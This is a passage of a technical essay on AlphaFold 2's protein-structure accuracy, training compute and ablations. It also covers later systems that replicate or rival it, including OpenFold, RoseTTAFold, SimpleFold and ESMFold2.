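AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on free modelling targets. Its median error for backbone carbon atoms was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. These errors exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein. AlQuraishi gives a median backbone error of 1.6 ångströms, which appears to cover all residues and, if so, is a fairer guide to whole structures.

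*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the CASP website's ranking and Baker's group came second with 92.1. The review describes these totals as sums of GDT_TS, but it also mentions a cut-off at −2, which makes sense only for Z-scores. As in CASP13, the ratio between two such totals doesn't show how much more accurate one group was than the other.

The lead was also unusually consistent. AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold 2 as the best method on 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third in CASP13. On some proteins the next best model scored around 20, no better than chance, while AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90. The organisers rated the CASP14 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets can't explain these results. After CASP13, AlQuraishi had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the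 late 2020s.

Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of these proteins were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 predicted each chain on its own. The other two had structures determined by NMR. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that the NMR structures may be less accurate, or that a network trained mostly on crystal structures may be worse at predicting proteins in solution, but two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

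AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside CASP. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains released after its training data ended, excluding those with a close template, and found a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms, again leaving out the worst 5% of residues. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate domains that CASP scores. AlphaFold 2 also estimated its accuracy for each residue, on a scale called pLDDT. Across 10,795 recent chains, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy.

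AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 effective sequences at a typical position, and rose little beyond about 100. Coevolution methods had usually needed hundreds or thousands of sequences to predict a protein's fold. AlphaFold 2 could therefore predict the structures of many proteins whose families had been too small for the older methods, even without further growth in the sequence databases. It was also weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contacts with other kinds of chains.

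### The final training run

DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of TPU v3 chips, which Google designed for neural networks. Each core processed one example at a time, a stretch of 256 residues cut from a longer protein. The initial training lasted about a week and used about 10 million examples. Fine-tuning lasted another four days and used stretches of 384 residues and, according to seongokryu, about 1.5 million examples. The PDB structures used for training dated from before May 2018. The network has about 93 million parameters, over four times as many as one of the first AlphaFold's networks.

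These figures imply that a core took nearly 8 seconds per example in the first week and about 30 seconds during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used stretches of protein 1.5 times as long, so work that grows with the cube of the length would take 3.4 times as long. That accounts for most of the difference, and larger alignments probably explain the rest. Training also reused the data heavily. If three quarters of the first 10 million examples came from the 355,993 predicted structures, the network trained on each of these about 21 times, usually on a different part of the protein.

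A TPU v3 core can perform about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, so the 11 days of training could have used at most about 7 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly 50 times the upper limit for the first AlphaFold. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. It has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2 and took more than 40 times as much computing to train.

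couteiral estimates the cost of training AlphaFold 2 at about 50,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or 80,000 dollars at Amazon's 2026 prices. That is $1.60 per hour. The original run took about 34,000 core-hours, and an A100 has a higher maximum speed than a TPU v3 core, so the estimate is unlikely to be too low for one run. DeepMind trained five models for the contest, however, as well as the earlier network that supplied the predicted structures. None of these figures includes the experiments that led to the design.

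Before the paper came out, AlQuraishi had expected that DeepMind solved some problems by brute force, but he concluded that almost the opposite was true. Training on short stretches of protein and adjusting the weights only for the last recycling pass saved a great deal of computing. He thought universities would find such engineering harder to match than the hardware, and estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same point.

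Predictions also took little compute. At CASP14, DeepMind ran the main part of the network several times on different selections of sequences from the alignment and averaged the results. This took 9.2 minutes on one V100 GPU for a protein of 384 residues. DeepMind later found that using a single selection was as accurate or very nearly so, and took 1.1 minutes, about an eighth of the time.

### What the ablations found

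Jumper and colleagues trained several variants of AlphaFold 2, each with something removed or replaced. They tested them on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 PDB chains without good templates. The paper presents the losses in a chart without printing the values. The chart's scale for the CASP14 domains extends to a loss of 20 GDT points, and the variants appear roughly in order from the smallest loss to the largest:

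1. No templates.
2. No additional training to predict distances from the pair representation.
3. Pair frequencies in place of the raw alignment.
4. No IPA, with coordinates computed directly from the first row of the MSA representation.
5. No training on hidden residues.
6. No recycling.
7. No triangle operations, pair bias or gates, with ordinary attention along rows and columns instead.
8. No end-to-end training, so that structural errors no longer adjust the Evoformer.
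9. Neither IPA nor recycling.

Removing templates made little difference, although for decades they had been the main route to an accurate model. Removing end-to-end training was among the most harmful single changes. Without it, the Evoformer learned only from the additional tasks, such as predicting distances, much as the networks of 2018 had done. The resulting drop in accuracy is good evidence that training on the finished structure was itself a substantial advance. The drop without the triangle operations is harder to attribute, because that variant also lacked the pair bias and the gates.

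Removing IPA barely changed performance as long as recycling remained, which surprised AlQuraishi because IPA is such an elaborate component. Removing both lowered accuracy considerably, especially for shallow alignments, probably because both can refine a rough structure. IPA does so directly in three dimensions, while recycling passes the result through the Evoformer again.

AlQuraishi also writes that removing recycling alone hardly mattered. A reader questioned this in the comments, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly, which the chart's order supports.

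For a similar effect with published numbers, one can look at the data. AlphaFold 2 searched two large databases containing metagenomic sequences, BFD and MGnify, as well as more conventional ones. DeepMind had built BFD for the purpose, with 2.2 billion sequences, and released it publicly, so several other CASP teams used it too. Jumper and colleagues ran the trained models again on the CASP14 proteins without one or both:

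| Databases removed | Mean loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| BFD and MGnify | 6.1 |

MGnify therefore added 0.7 points when BFD was available and 5.7 when it was not, so its contribution has no single value. Adding the losses from removing each database alone would put their combined contribution at 1.1 points instead of 6.1. The same difficulty applies to IPA and recycling, and to dividing the whole improvement into percentages. In the database tests, scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few rose or fell by more than 20 points.

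### Skipping parts of a trained network

Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, examined which parts the trained network relies on. They used DeepMind's weights and skipped one type of operation in all 48 blocks, without retraining. They tested 154 proteins of fewer than 700 residues, all of which the intact network predicted well.

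Skipping triangle attention had little effect on most proteins. Skipping the multiplicative update had very uneven effects, and skipping both gave poor results. Column attention mattered most among the types of attention. When it was the only type left and the multiplicative updates were still in place, the median loss in TM-score was just 0.089. (The study's text describes row and column attention the other way round from DeepMind's paper, but the names in the code it used match DeepMind's.) The biggest losses came from skipping the transitions, the small networks that process each cell separately. Skipping those in the pair representation lowered the TM-score by a median of 0.765, and skipping those in the MSA representation lowered it by a median of 0.829, which left almost nothing of the correct fold.

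Skipping a component shows what one trained network uses, but retraining without it is a better measure of what the component adds to the design, because the retrained network can learn to do the same work in another way. For example, Hayes and Krishnan found that the full network needed the final pair representation far more than the final MSA representation. Yet in DeepMind's variant trained without IPA, the structure came entirely from the first row of the MSA representation, and the results were nearly as good. The results for the transitions therefore don't show that these layers were DeepMind's most valuable idea. Such layers are standard in networks that use attention, and the rest of the network had learned to depend on their output.

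Although DeepMind retrained the model for its ablations, it compared designs only at a fixed amount of data and broadly similar training compute. The full design performed better with those resources than the simpler variants did. The ablations may overstate this advantage somewhat, since DeepMind presumably tuned the training procedure for the full network and not for each variant.

The ablations also don't show whether a plainer network could have caught up with more computing. Testing this would mean enlarging a network without triangle operations or end-to-end training, training it for much longer and seeing whether the difference shrank, which none of the published variants does. Extra computing might have let a plain network learn geometric consistency from examples, or the network might have memorised the limited number of known structures. Eightfold averaging did not help, but this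 is not evidence either way, because it increased the computing for each prediction and left the training unchanged.

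## Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 with less data, less computing and simpler parts

DeepMind's ablations compared versions of AlphaFold 2 trained on the same data with similar amounts of computing. Other groups have since retrained the network on a small fraction of the known structures, designed a rival from an outline of the method, spread the training over thousands of processors and replaced the specialized architecture with general-purpose layers. AlphaFold 2's design turns out to learn a great deal from few structures, although the popular claim that it was worth a hundredfold increase in data is probably an overestimate. Simpler networks have come fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on easier proteins but remain well behind on hard ones.

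### Retraining the network from scratch

In 2021 DeepMind released the trained network, but not the training code or the alignments needed to retrain it. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes an open version from AlQuraishi's laboratory and its collaborators. OpenFold performs the same calculations as AlphaFold 2, so parameters trained for one also work in the other.

OpenFold was trained on about 132,000 unique protein chains from the PDB and on structures that the original AlphaFold 2 had predicted for another 270,000 sequences, so the replication was not fully independent. Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100 chips, or nearly seven weeks. *OpenProteinSet* reports average GDT_TS scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from CASP15, held in 2022. The difference is well within the margin of error.

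OpenFold gained most of its accuracy early in training, reaching about 90% of its final lDDT (local distance difference test) score after 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total, and 95% after 2,500. lDDT compares the distances between all pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the true structure. The score is the share of these distances that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, averaged over the four thresholds. Ahdritz and colleagues calculated it using only alpha carbons.

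The model reached 90% of its final lDDT score in the first 3% of training. The final score was about 0.90, so the early score was about 0.81. The remaining 97% of training still cut the shortfall from a perfect score roughly in half, from 0.19 to 0.10. The fine-tuning stage hardly changed the overall scores and mainly removed chemical errors, such as overlapping atoms.

OpenFold also learned to predict small pieces of a protein before large ones. After 3,000 steps, about 4% of the initial training, stretches of ten residues averaged about 90 GDT_TS and whole proteins about 70. It learned helices first, then sheets, then the rarer local shapes.

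### Training on a hundredth of the structures

Because accuracy rose early in training, Ahdritz and colleagues could train many variants briefly. They drew random subsets of 1,000 to 17,000 chains and trained a new network on each for at least 7,000 steps. They left out the predicted structures because these would have passed on information from the full archive.

With 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, lDDT passed 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 with all the data. Going from 1,000 chains to 10,000 raised lDDT by about 0.17, while the next thirteenfold increase added about 0.02. So a shortage of structures did not limit the network at this stage of training. The runs were too short to show whether 10,000 chains would also be enough to reach 0.90.

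These experiments limited only the structures used for training. Each network still received full alignments from enormous sequence databases. Earlier coevolution methods had predicted folds from alignments without training on any structures. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the architecture works on problems without a coevolutionary signal.

### Was the method worth a hundred times the data?

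The network trained on 1,000 chains, 0.76% of the total, reached an lDDT of 0.64, compared with a median of 0.62 for the first AlphaFold in CASP13. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new architecture made AlphaFold 2 a hundred times as data-efficient as its predecessor.

John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, repeated the claim in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). He said that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1% of the PDB was more accurate than the first AlphaFold, and that its ideas were therefore worth a hundredfold increase in data. He said the reduced set had "something like 15,000" structures, but that would be about 10% of the archive, and the 1% run used 1,000 chains.

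The claim treats method as a multiplier of data:

M(A) = N_old(A) / N_new(A),

where N_old(A) and N_new(A) are the numbers of training structures that the old and new methods need to reach accuracy A. Ahdritz and colleagues take N_new as 1,000 and N_old as more than 100,000. But DeepMind trained the first AlphaFold on 29,427 protein domains, which would make the ratio about 30.

The two scores also come from different proteins. OpenFold was tested on targets from CAMEO, the weekly blind test, which tend to be easier than CASP's. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged an lDDT of 0.89 on one set of CAMEO targets and 0.86 on CASP14 proteins, and that weaker systems lost more. A difference of about 0.03 would erase the 1,000-chain network's lead of 0.02 but not the 10,000-chain network's lead of 0.19, so the multiplier is at least about 3. A range of 3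 to 30 seems fair.

N_old is known only at the level of accuracy the first AlphaFold reached. Nobody knows how much more data it would have needed to reach a higher level, or whether any amount would have been enough. Even a multiplier of 30 therefore would not mean that the first AlphaFold would have matched AlphaFold 2 if it had been given 30 times as many structures.

The amount of computing differed in this comparison too. At DeepMind's training speed, 7,000 steps would take at most about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly three times the upper limit for the first AlphaFold's four networks. Jumper also said the two AlphaFolds used exactly the same data. They had roughly the same experimental structures available, but AlphaFold 2 also trained on its own predictions and searched a new metagenomic database.

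### Withholding whole kinds of fold

A random thousand chains still includes many kinds of protein. To test how well the network predicts unfamiliar kinds, Ahdritz and colleagues removed entire categories of the standard CATH classification from the training data. Its broadest level, class, sorts domains by whether they consist mainly of helices, mainly of sheets or of both. Architecture describes how those elements are arranged in space, and topology also includes how the chain connects them. The table gives the average lDDT on the same CAMEO proteins as before.

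| Training set | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All available topologies | 0.81 |
| Half of them | 0.79 |
| A tenth | 0.68 |
| A twentieth | 0.57 |
| All available architectures | 0.80 |
| Half of them | 0.76 |
| A tenth | 0.63 |
| A twentieth | 0.59 |
| Mainly helical proteins only | 0.69 |
| Mainly sheet proteins only | 0.71 |

The variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. A network trained on about 2,000 chains from a twentieth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 1,000 random chains.

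The last two rows are the most surprising, although both training sets were large (15,400 and 21,100 chains) and each contained a few examples of the missing element. The network trained on helical proteins accurately predicted the helices of the rice protein Lsi1, but it failed to form proper sheets in TMED1, a human protein made almost entirely of sheets. The network trained on sheets had the opposite problem, though neither of the poor predictions was a complete failure. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mostly from local patterns and relies little on having seen the whole fold before.

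This ability has limits, particularly for the few proteins that can switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained with each protein's alternative shapes withheld. CFold predicted 57% of the withheld shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

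### RoseTTAFold: a university design

At the CASP14 conference in 2020, DeepMind presented only an outline of its method. Baker's university laboratory used that outline to develop RoseTTAFold, which it published within eight months.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, took five ideas from the presentation: raw alignments, attention in place of convolutions, information exchange between the alignment and a table of residue pairs, direct refinement of coordinates, and end-to-end training. Their first successful network had two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the pairs, and was considerably better than trRosetta. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates so that the network could revise all three together, whereas AlphaFold 2 leaves the coordinates until last.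 The three-track network beat the two-track one with identical training sets and similar attention layers, so this gain came from the method.

RoseTTAFold was the best server in a blind CAMEO test on 69 medium and hard targets, but it did not match AlphaFold 2. When Wang and colleagues later ran both on 70 CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged 56.2 GDT_TS and AlphaFold 2 averaged 78.3. AlphaFold 2 had scored higher in CASP14 itself, partly because CASP scores domains separately and this test used whole chains. The 22-point gap between the two programs probably somewhat overstates the difference, because Wang and colleagues used the version of RoseTTAFold that outputs coordinates directly. Baek and colleagues had found it less accurate than the version that passes predicted distances and angles to Rosetta.

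Baek and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the gap: limited memory, which restricted the size of their networks; differences in architecture or loss function; and DeepMind's greater use of computing power for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on individual proteins, but it later succeeded with single short runs, so this last explanation is unlikely for most targets.

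Because of limited memory, Baek and colleagues could not train on large proteins whole, so they used pairs of separate segments totalling 260 residues and combined the results afterwards. They also attributed the weaker results of direct coordinate output partly to memory limits. But AlphaFold 2 also trained on stretches of 256 residues, and its self-distillation and loss function were different, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two systems better hardware would have closed.

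RoseTTAFold2, which Baker's group released in 2023, mostly closed the gap. It averaged 74.0 on the same 70 proteins and matched AlphaFold 2 on the easier CAMEO set. Closing the gap took less time than the five or six years AlQuraishi had thought universities would need on their own, probably because the group already knew which ideas worked.

### ScaleFold: a week's training in ten hours

*ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024), from the chipmaker Nvidia, cut AlphaFold 2's initial training from a week to less than ten hours, using up to 2,080 H100 GPUs.

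The usual way to train this network on many processors gives each one a single protein from every batch. Training fails to converge with batches of more than 256 proteins, so this approach can use at most 256 processors. Zhu and colleagues split the work on each protein among eight GPUs, which let them train on 2,048, and used another 32 to measure accuracy. They found that heavy arithmetic took only 24% of the running time, while operations limited by memory speed took 65%, so they merged many small operations and used less precise numbers. They also let the program start on whichever proteins were ready, because about a tenth of the batches took far longer to prepare than the rest.

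None of this changed the network's design or its target, an lDDT of 0.9. Reaching that target took 50,000 to 60,000 steps, or 12 to 15 million training examples, compared with 10 million in DeepMind's initial training. Splitting each protein across eight GPUs also wasted capacity, since they completed a step only 2.8 times as fast as one GPU. The run used about 20,800 GPU-hours, close to DeepMind's 21,500 core-hours, but an H100 can perform about 16 times as many operations per second as a TPU v3 core. ScaleFold therefore finishes training sooner, but it provides no evidence that the same number of operations can produce a more accurate model.

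Shorter training times can still help research. A group that needs the result of one experiment before designing the next could do two full training runs a day instead of one a week, if it could pay for them.

By contrast, Ahdritz and colleagues, who developed OpenFold, found a small change that made training more computationally efficient. AlphaFold 2's main loss function includes a cap on large errors, which DeepMind had applied to every protein in about 90% of the batches. Early in training, most errors exceed the cap, so the network learns little from those batches. Ahdritz and colleagues instead applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch, and the network reached high accuracy about 30% sooner. All 15 test runs with the new rule converged quickly, compared with two of five under the old one.

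### SimpleFold: general-purpose layers

All these projects kept AlphaFold 2's specialised design or a similar one. Many machine learning researchers expect general methods with enough computing to overtake designs that build in human knowledge, a view that the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 was the opposite of that lesson as people try to apply it, because the team had limited data and built many specialised parts to get the most from that data.

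Wang and colleagues at Apple built SimpleFold from standard transformer blocks, the kind of layer that language models use, with no alignment, pair representation or triangle operations. It also lacks AlphaFold 2's built-in treatment of rotation. Instead, they rotated the training structures at random so that the network would learn that orientation doesn't matter. Leaving out the built-in treatment probably reduces accuracy a little, since Jumper estimates that removing it from AlphaFold 2 lost only about two of the 30 or so GDT points that separated that model from the first AlphaFold.

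In place of an alignment, SimpleFold receives a description of the sequence from ESM2, a protein language model with 3 billion parameters. It then produces a structure by flow matching, a method from image generation. During training, the program mixes the true coordinates x with random noise ε:

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network sees the mixture and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. If an atom's true coordinate is 8 and the noise is 2, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 3.5 and the correct answer is 6. To predict a new protein, the program starts from noise and moves all the atoms in the predicted direction in up to 500 small steps. A second term in the loss function, modelled on lDDT, improves the distances between nearby atoms.

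Wang and colleagues trained six sizes of the network. The table compares the smallest and the largest with AlphaFold 2 and with ESMFold, which combines ESM2 with an architecture similar to AlphaFold 2's. The parameter counts exclude ESM2. The operation counts are for one pass through the network with a 256-residue protein.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per pass | GDT_TS, CASP14 (70 proteins) | GDT_TS, CAMEO (183 proteins) |
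|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | 31 trillion | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 3.4 trillion | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| SimpleFold-100M | 94 million | 0.07 trillion | 51.3 | 74.6 |
| SimpleFold-3B | 2.86 billion | 1.4 trillion | 63.9 | 80.2 |

SimpleFold-3B came within about 4 points of AlphaFold 2 on the CAMEO proteins but was 14 behind on the harder CASP14 set. Wang and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's strength on CASP14 partly to templates, but they ran it without templates in this test. The alignments are a more likely reason, because AlphaFold 2's architecture gave it no clear advantage when there was little or no evolutionary information to use. SimpleFold-3B averaged 87.7 to AlphaFold 2's 85.0 on 62 artificially designed proteins, and 72.8 to AlphaFold 2's 74.7 on 77 natural proteins with no known relatives.

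Larger versions of SimpleFold were more accurate, but the gains shrank as the models grew. On CASP14, going from 94 million to 360 million parameters raised the score by 7.2 points. Going from 1.6 billion to 2.9 billion raised it by only 0.9, even though the largest model also trained on about four times as many structures.

SimpleFold's low number of operations per pass understates its total computation, because each prediction needs hundreds of passes. With 500 steps, the largest model, SimpleFold-3B, performs about 690 trillion operations on a protein of 256 residues, compared with about 124 trillion for AlphaFold 2's usual four passes. On an H100, SimpleFold-3B took 37 seconds and AlphaFold 2 took 8 seconds, not counting AlphaFold 2's search for related sequences. At 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds, but SimpleFold-3B took 45 seconds when run with 200 steps.

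Training the mid-sized version, which has 700 million parameters, for 400,000 steps of 512 structures each took about 2 × 10^20 operations, assuming a training step requires three times as much computation as a forward pass. That is a small fraction of the upper limit for AlphaFold 2, 7 × 10^21. A step for the largest model requires about 27 times as much computation as one for the mid-sized version. These figures exclude the computation used to train ESM2 and to predict millions of training structures.

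### Scale or borrowed knowledge?

SimpleFold-3B trained on nearly 9 million structures. Fewer than 2% came from experiments, and AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. A general-purpose network like this one might therefore do well only because it learns to reproduce the predictions of specialised networks.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the 700-million-parameter version. They first trained it on about 160,000 experimental structures from the PDB alone. They used the resulting model to predict structures for the sequences in their usual training set, trained a new model on those predictions, and then repeated the process once.

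| Source of the training structures | GDT_TS, CASP14 | GDT_TS, CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 50.1 | 72.6 |
| SimpleFold's own predictions, first round | 55.6 | 74.1 |
| SimpleFold's own predictions, second round | 56.5 | 74.9 |
| Experiments plus AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predictions | 59.1 | 78.8 |

SimpleFold scored 2.6 points higher on CASP14 and 3.9 points higher on CAMEO when trained on the borrowed predictions than when trained on its own. So most of its accuracy does not depend on copying AlphaFold 2. The self-trained version still had some indirect help, because Wang and colleagues had originally chosen many of the sequences based on how confident AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold was in its predictions. It also relied on ESM2, which had learned from a vast number of sequences.

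But scale has not replaced the specialised design either. The self-trained model was 22 points behind AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, and even the largest SimpleFold, with borrowed predictions, was 14 behind. SimpleFold lacks both the alignments and the specialised architecture, so these gaps don't show how much each contributes.

### Dropping triangle attention but keeping the pairs

A more controlled comparison gave every network the same alignments. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, worked with Boltz-1, an open model based on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2. They trained three versions of its main network:

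- the original, with triangle attention and triangle multiplication;
- Pairmixer, which updates the pair representation by triangle multiplication and simple layers for each cell, without any attention;
- a plain transformer, which updates only the sequence and leaves the pair representation unchanged.

Pairmixer matched the original's accuracy, an average lDDT of 0.78 at the largest size, with 34% less training time. It also predicted structures faster, by a factor of four on inputs of about 2,000 residues. DeepMind had already found that AlphaFold 2 worked well with either triangle operation alone, so triangle attention seems to have been largely redundant. Jumper recalls that deleting the convolutional layers from an early version of AlphaFold 2 surprisingly made it more accurate.

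With equal training time, the plain transformer did worse than Pairmixer at all three sizes. On structures of antibodies bound to their targets, the original and Pairmixer each succeeded in 23% of cases and the transformer in 8%. The transformer did slightly better only on RNA, in a test of just 27 structures.

Further tests of triangle multiplication in the trained Pairmixer suggest that the network relies on a small number of strong relationships, some of them between very distant parts of the sequence. Accuracy hardly changed when Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues ignored the 75% of pair entries with the smallest values, but it fell rapidly when they ignored more than 25% at random. It also fell substantially when they kept only pairs of positions at most 256 apart in the sequence.

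With equal data and training time, the pair representation clearly helped. But the comparison included no models larger than Boltz-1, and nobody has yet trained a plain transformer with both alignments and the millions of structures used to train SimpleFold.

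## Protein language models: ESMFold and ESMFold2

AlphaFold 2 needs a new database search for every protein, because much of its accuracy comes from an alignment of related sequences. A protein language model needs only the protein's own sequence. It has already been trained on millions or billions of others, and its parameters hold much of the information an alignment would provide. ESMFold, which Meta built on such a model in 2022, was fast but much less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on hard proteins. ESMFold2, released in May 2026, comes close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on single chains without an alignment and equals it with one. It required far more sequences and training compute than ESMFold. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns general rules of folding from the extra scale or mainly stores coevolution statistics for more protein families.

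### Training on hidden residues

A protein language model is a transformer that learns to fill in missing amino acids. The training program hides a random set M of residues in a sequence, and the network gives a probability for each possible amino acid at every hidden position. The loss is

Loss = −Σ_{i in M} ln p(x_i | x_visible),

where x_i is the true residue at position i and x_visible is the part of the sequence left unmasked. If the network gives the true residue a probability of 25%, that residue adds 1.39 to the loss. A blind guess among twenty amino acids would add 3.00. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per hidden residue. A perplexity of 20 is no better than blind guessing, and a perplexity of 6 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely amino acids.

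The task resembles the pseudolikelihood fit for Potts models, but a language model uses one set of parameters for all proteins and trains on unaligned sequences. It predicts hidden residues better if it learns which positions vary together, even when they are far apart in the chain. Because the task requires no known structures, the training data can include nearly every known sequence.

### Finding contacts inside the network

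The loss contains no information about which residues touch, yet researchers can extract accurate contact maps from the trained network. The method that needs less computation uses the network's attention weights. Each attention head, one of many parallel attention calculations, gives a weight to every pair of positions, producing a table shaped like a contact map. Most heads have little to do with structure. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, cites an earlier finding that 6 of the 480 heads in one model carried most of the contact information. Thorstenson ranked the heads of several models on ten proteins of known structure, then averaged the tables from the best heads. Predicting a new protein's contacts this way takes a single pass through the network.

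One can also change the input and measure how the output responds. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, replaced each residue in turn with every other amino acid and calculated

J_ij(a,b) = s_j(b | x with a at position i) − s_j(b | x),

where s_j(b | x) is the network's score for amino acid b at position j, before it converts scores to probabilities. For each pair of positions this gives a 20 × 20 table of changes. The program adds up their squares, takes the square root and subtracts the background level for the two positions. Large values indicate likely contacts. A protein of 200 residues needs 3,801 passes, one for the original sequence and 19 for each position.

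In a Potts model, replacing x_i with a at position i changes the score for b at position j by exactly e_ij(a,b) − e_ij(x_i,b), so the same procedure recovers the model's pair terms. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare ESM-2, the language model behind ESMFold, directly with classical coevolution. They used 1,431 proteins, each with more than 1,000 sequences in its alignment. Of the L/2 long-range contacts predicted most confidently, 67% were correct for a linear coevolution model fitted to the alignment and 80% for ESM-2 by perturbation. A small contact predictor trained on known structures and attached to ESM-2 reached 87%.

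Averaging attention heads worked even better than perturbation in almost every model Thorstenson tested. Both methods failed on two models trained to predict each residue only from those before it. This suggests that context on both sides of a gap matters, although those two models also differed from the others in other ways.

### ESM-2 and the first ESMFold

Alexander Rives's team, then at Meta, trained ESM-2 in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, the training data included about 65 million distinct sequences. The team sampled evenly from 43 million clusters of similar sequences to keep heavily sequenced families from dominating.

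Zhang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 in their experiments because it performed about as well as the 15-billion-parameter version. They also found that ESM-2's couplings became more similar to those of the linear model as the network grew, but that the similarity levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

ESMFold passes ESM-2's internal representation of a sequence to a folding network that is similar to AlphaFold 2's and is trained on known structures. In Apple's SimpleFold tests, ESMFold scored about 2 GDT_TS points below AlphaFold 2 on the easier CAMEO proteins and 16 below on the CASP14 set.

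Moving evolutionary information from an alignment into a model's parameters did not remove the need for related sequences. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results in which ESM-2's accuracy, at every model size, depended strongly on how many similar sequences its training data contained. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, says his team found that ESMFold was not especially good at unusual proteins, particularly those from metagenomic data.

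### ESMC and ESMFold2

Rives's team later worked at the company EvolutionaryScale. Biohub, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's biomedical research institute, has since acquired it. EvolutionaryScale developed two families of models in parallel: ESM3, for generating new proteins to a user's specifications, and ESM Cambrian (ESMC), for describing existing ones. ESMFold2 uses ESMC.

ESMC was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, roughly 56 times as many as ESM-2 by the count in Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of seminar slides on Biohub's preprint. Most of the new sequences came from metagenomic samples. The table combines the training figures with comparisons from EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, which are based on how accurately the models predict contacts in CASP15 proteins.

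| Model | Layers | Training compute (FLOP) | Contact accuracy compared with ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, 300 million parameters | 30 | 1.26 × 10^22 | similar to 650 million |
| ESMC, 600 million parameters | 36 | 2.17 × 10^22 | similar to 3 billion |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 80 | 2.37 × 10^23 | well above every size |

Each of the three models processed 6.2 trillion residues, counting repeats. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (here, a residue). For the largest model, that gives about 2.2 × 10^23 operations, close to the published figure.

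ESMFold2 keeps the 6-billion-parameter ESMC fixed and trains a folding network on top of it. The folding network combines the outputs of all of ESMC's layers into a pair representation and refines it by running the same Pairmixer layers, which have no triangle attention, up to ten times. It then turns random noise into atomic coordinates. ESMFold2 can also take an alignment as input, but doesn't need one.

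*Biological Molecules as Language* gives results for single protein chains on a test set called FoldBench:

| Model | lDDT without an alignment | lDDT with an alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Chai-1 | 0.81 | – |
| AlphaFold 3 | – | 0.89 |
| Protenix-v1 | – | 0.89 |

With the alignment added, ESMFold2 fell 0.11 short of a perfect score instead of 0.15. So ESMC, even after training on 2.8 billion sequences, had not learned everything that a search for a protein's relatives could supply. ESMFold2 rivals AlphaFold 3 on complexes of antibodies with their targets, even without alignments.

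Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast page on the release, presents ESMFold2 as a victory for Sutton's bitter lesson about general methods. That fits ESMC, a fairly standard transformer, better than it fits the rest of the system, because the folding network still has a pair representation and triangle multiplication. According to a footnote on the page, the training data also included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so ESMFold2 depends indirectly on alignments even when it runs without one.

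### One large training run in place of many searches

Training the largest ESMC model took nearly as much computing as training GPT-3, and about 34 times the upper limit for AlphaFold 2's final training run. This excludes the computing used to train the folding network. Using this much computing is worthwhile if the model then predicts the structures of enough proteins without a database search for each one.

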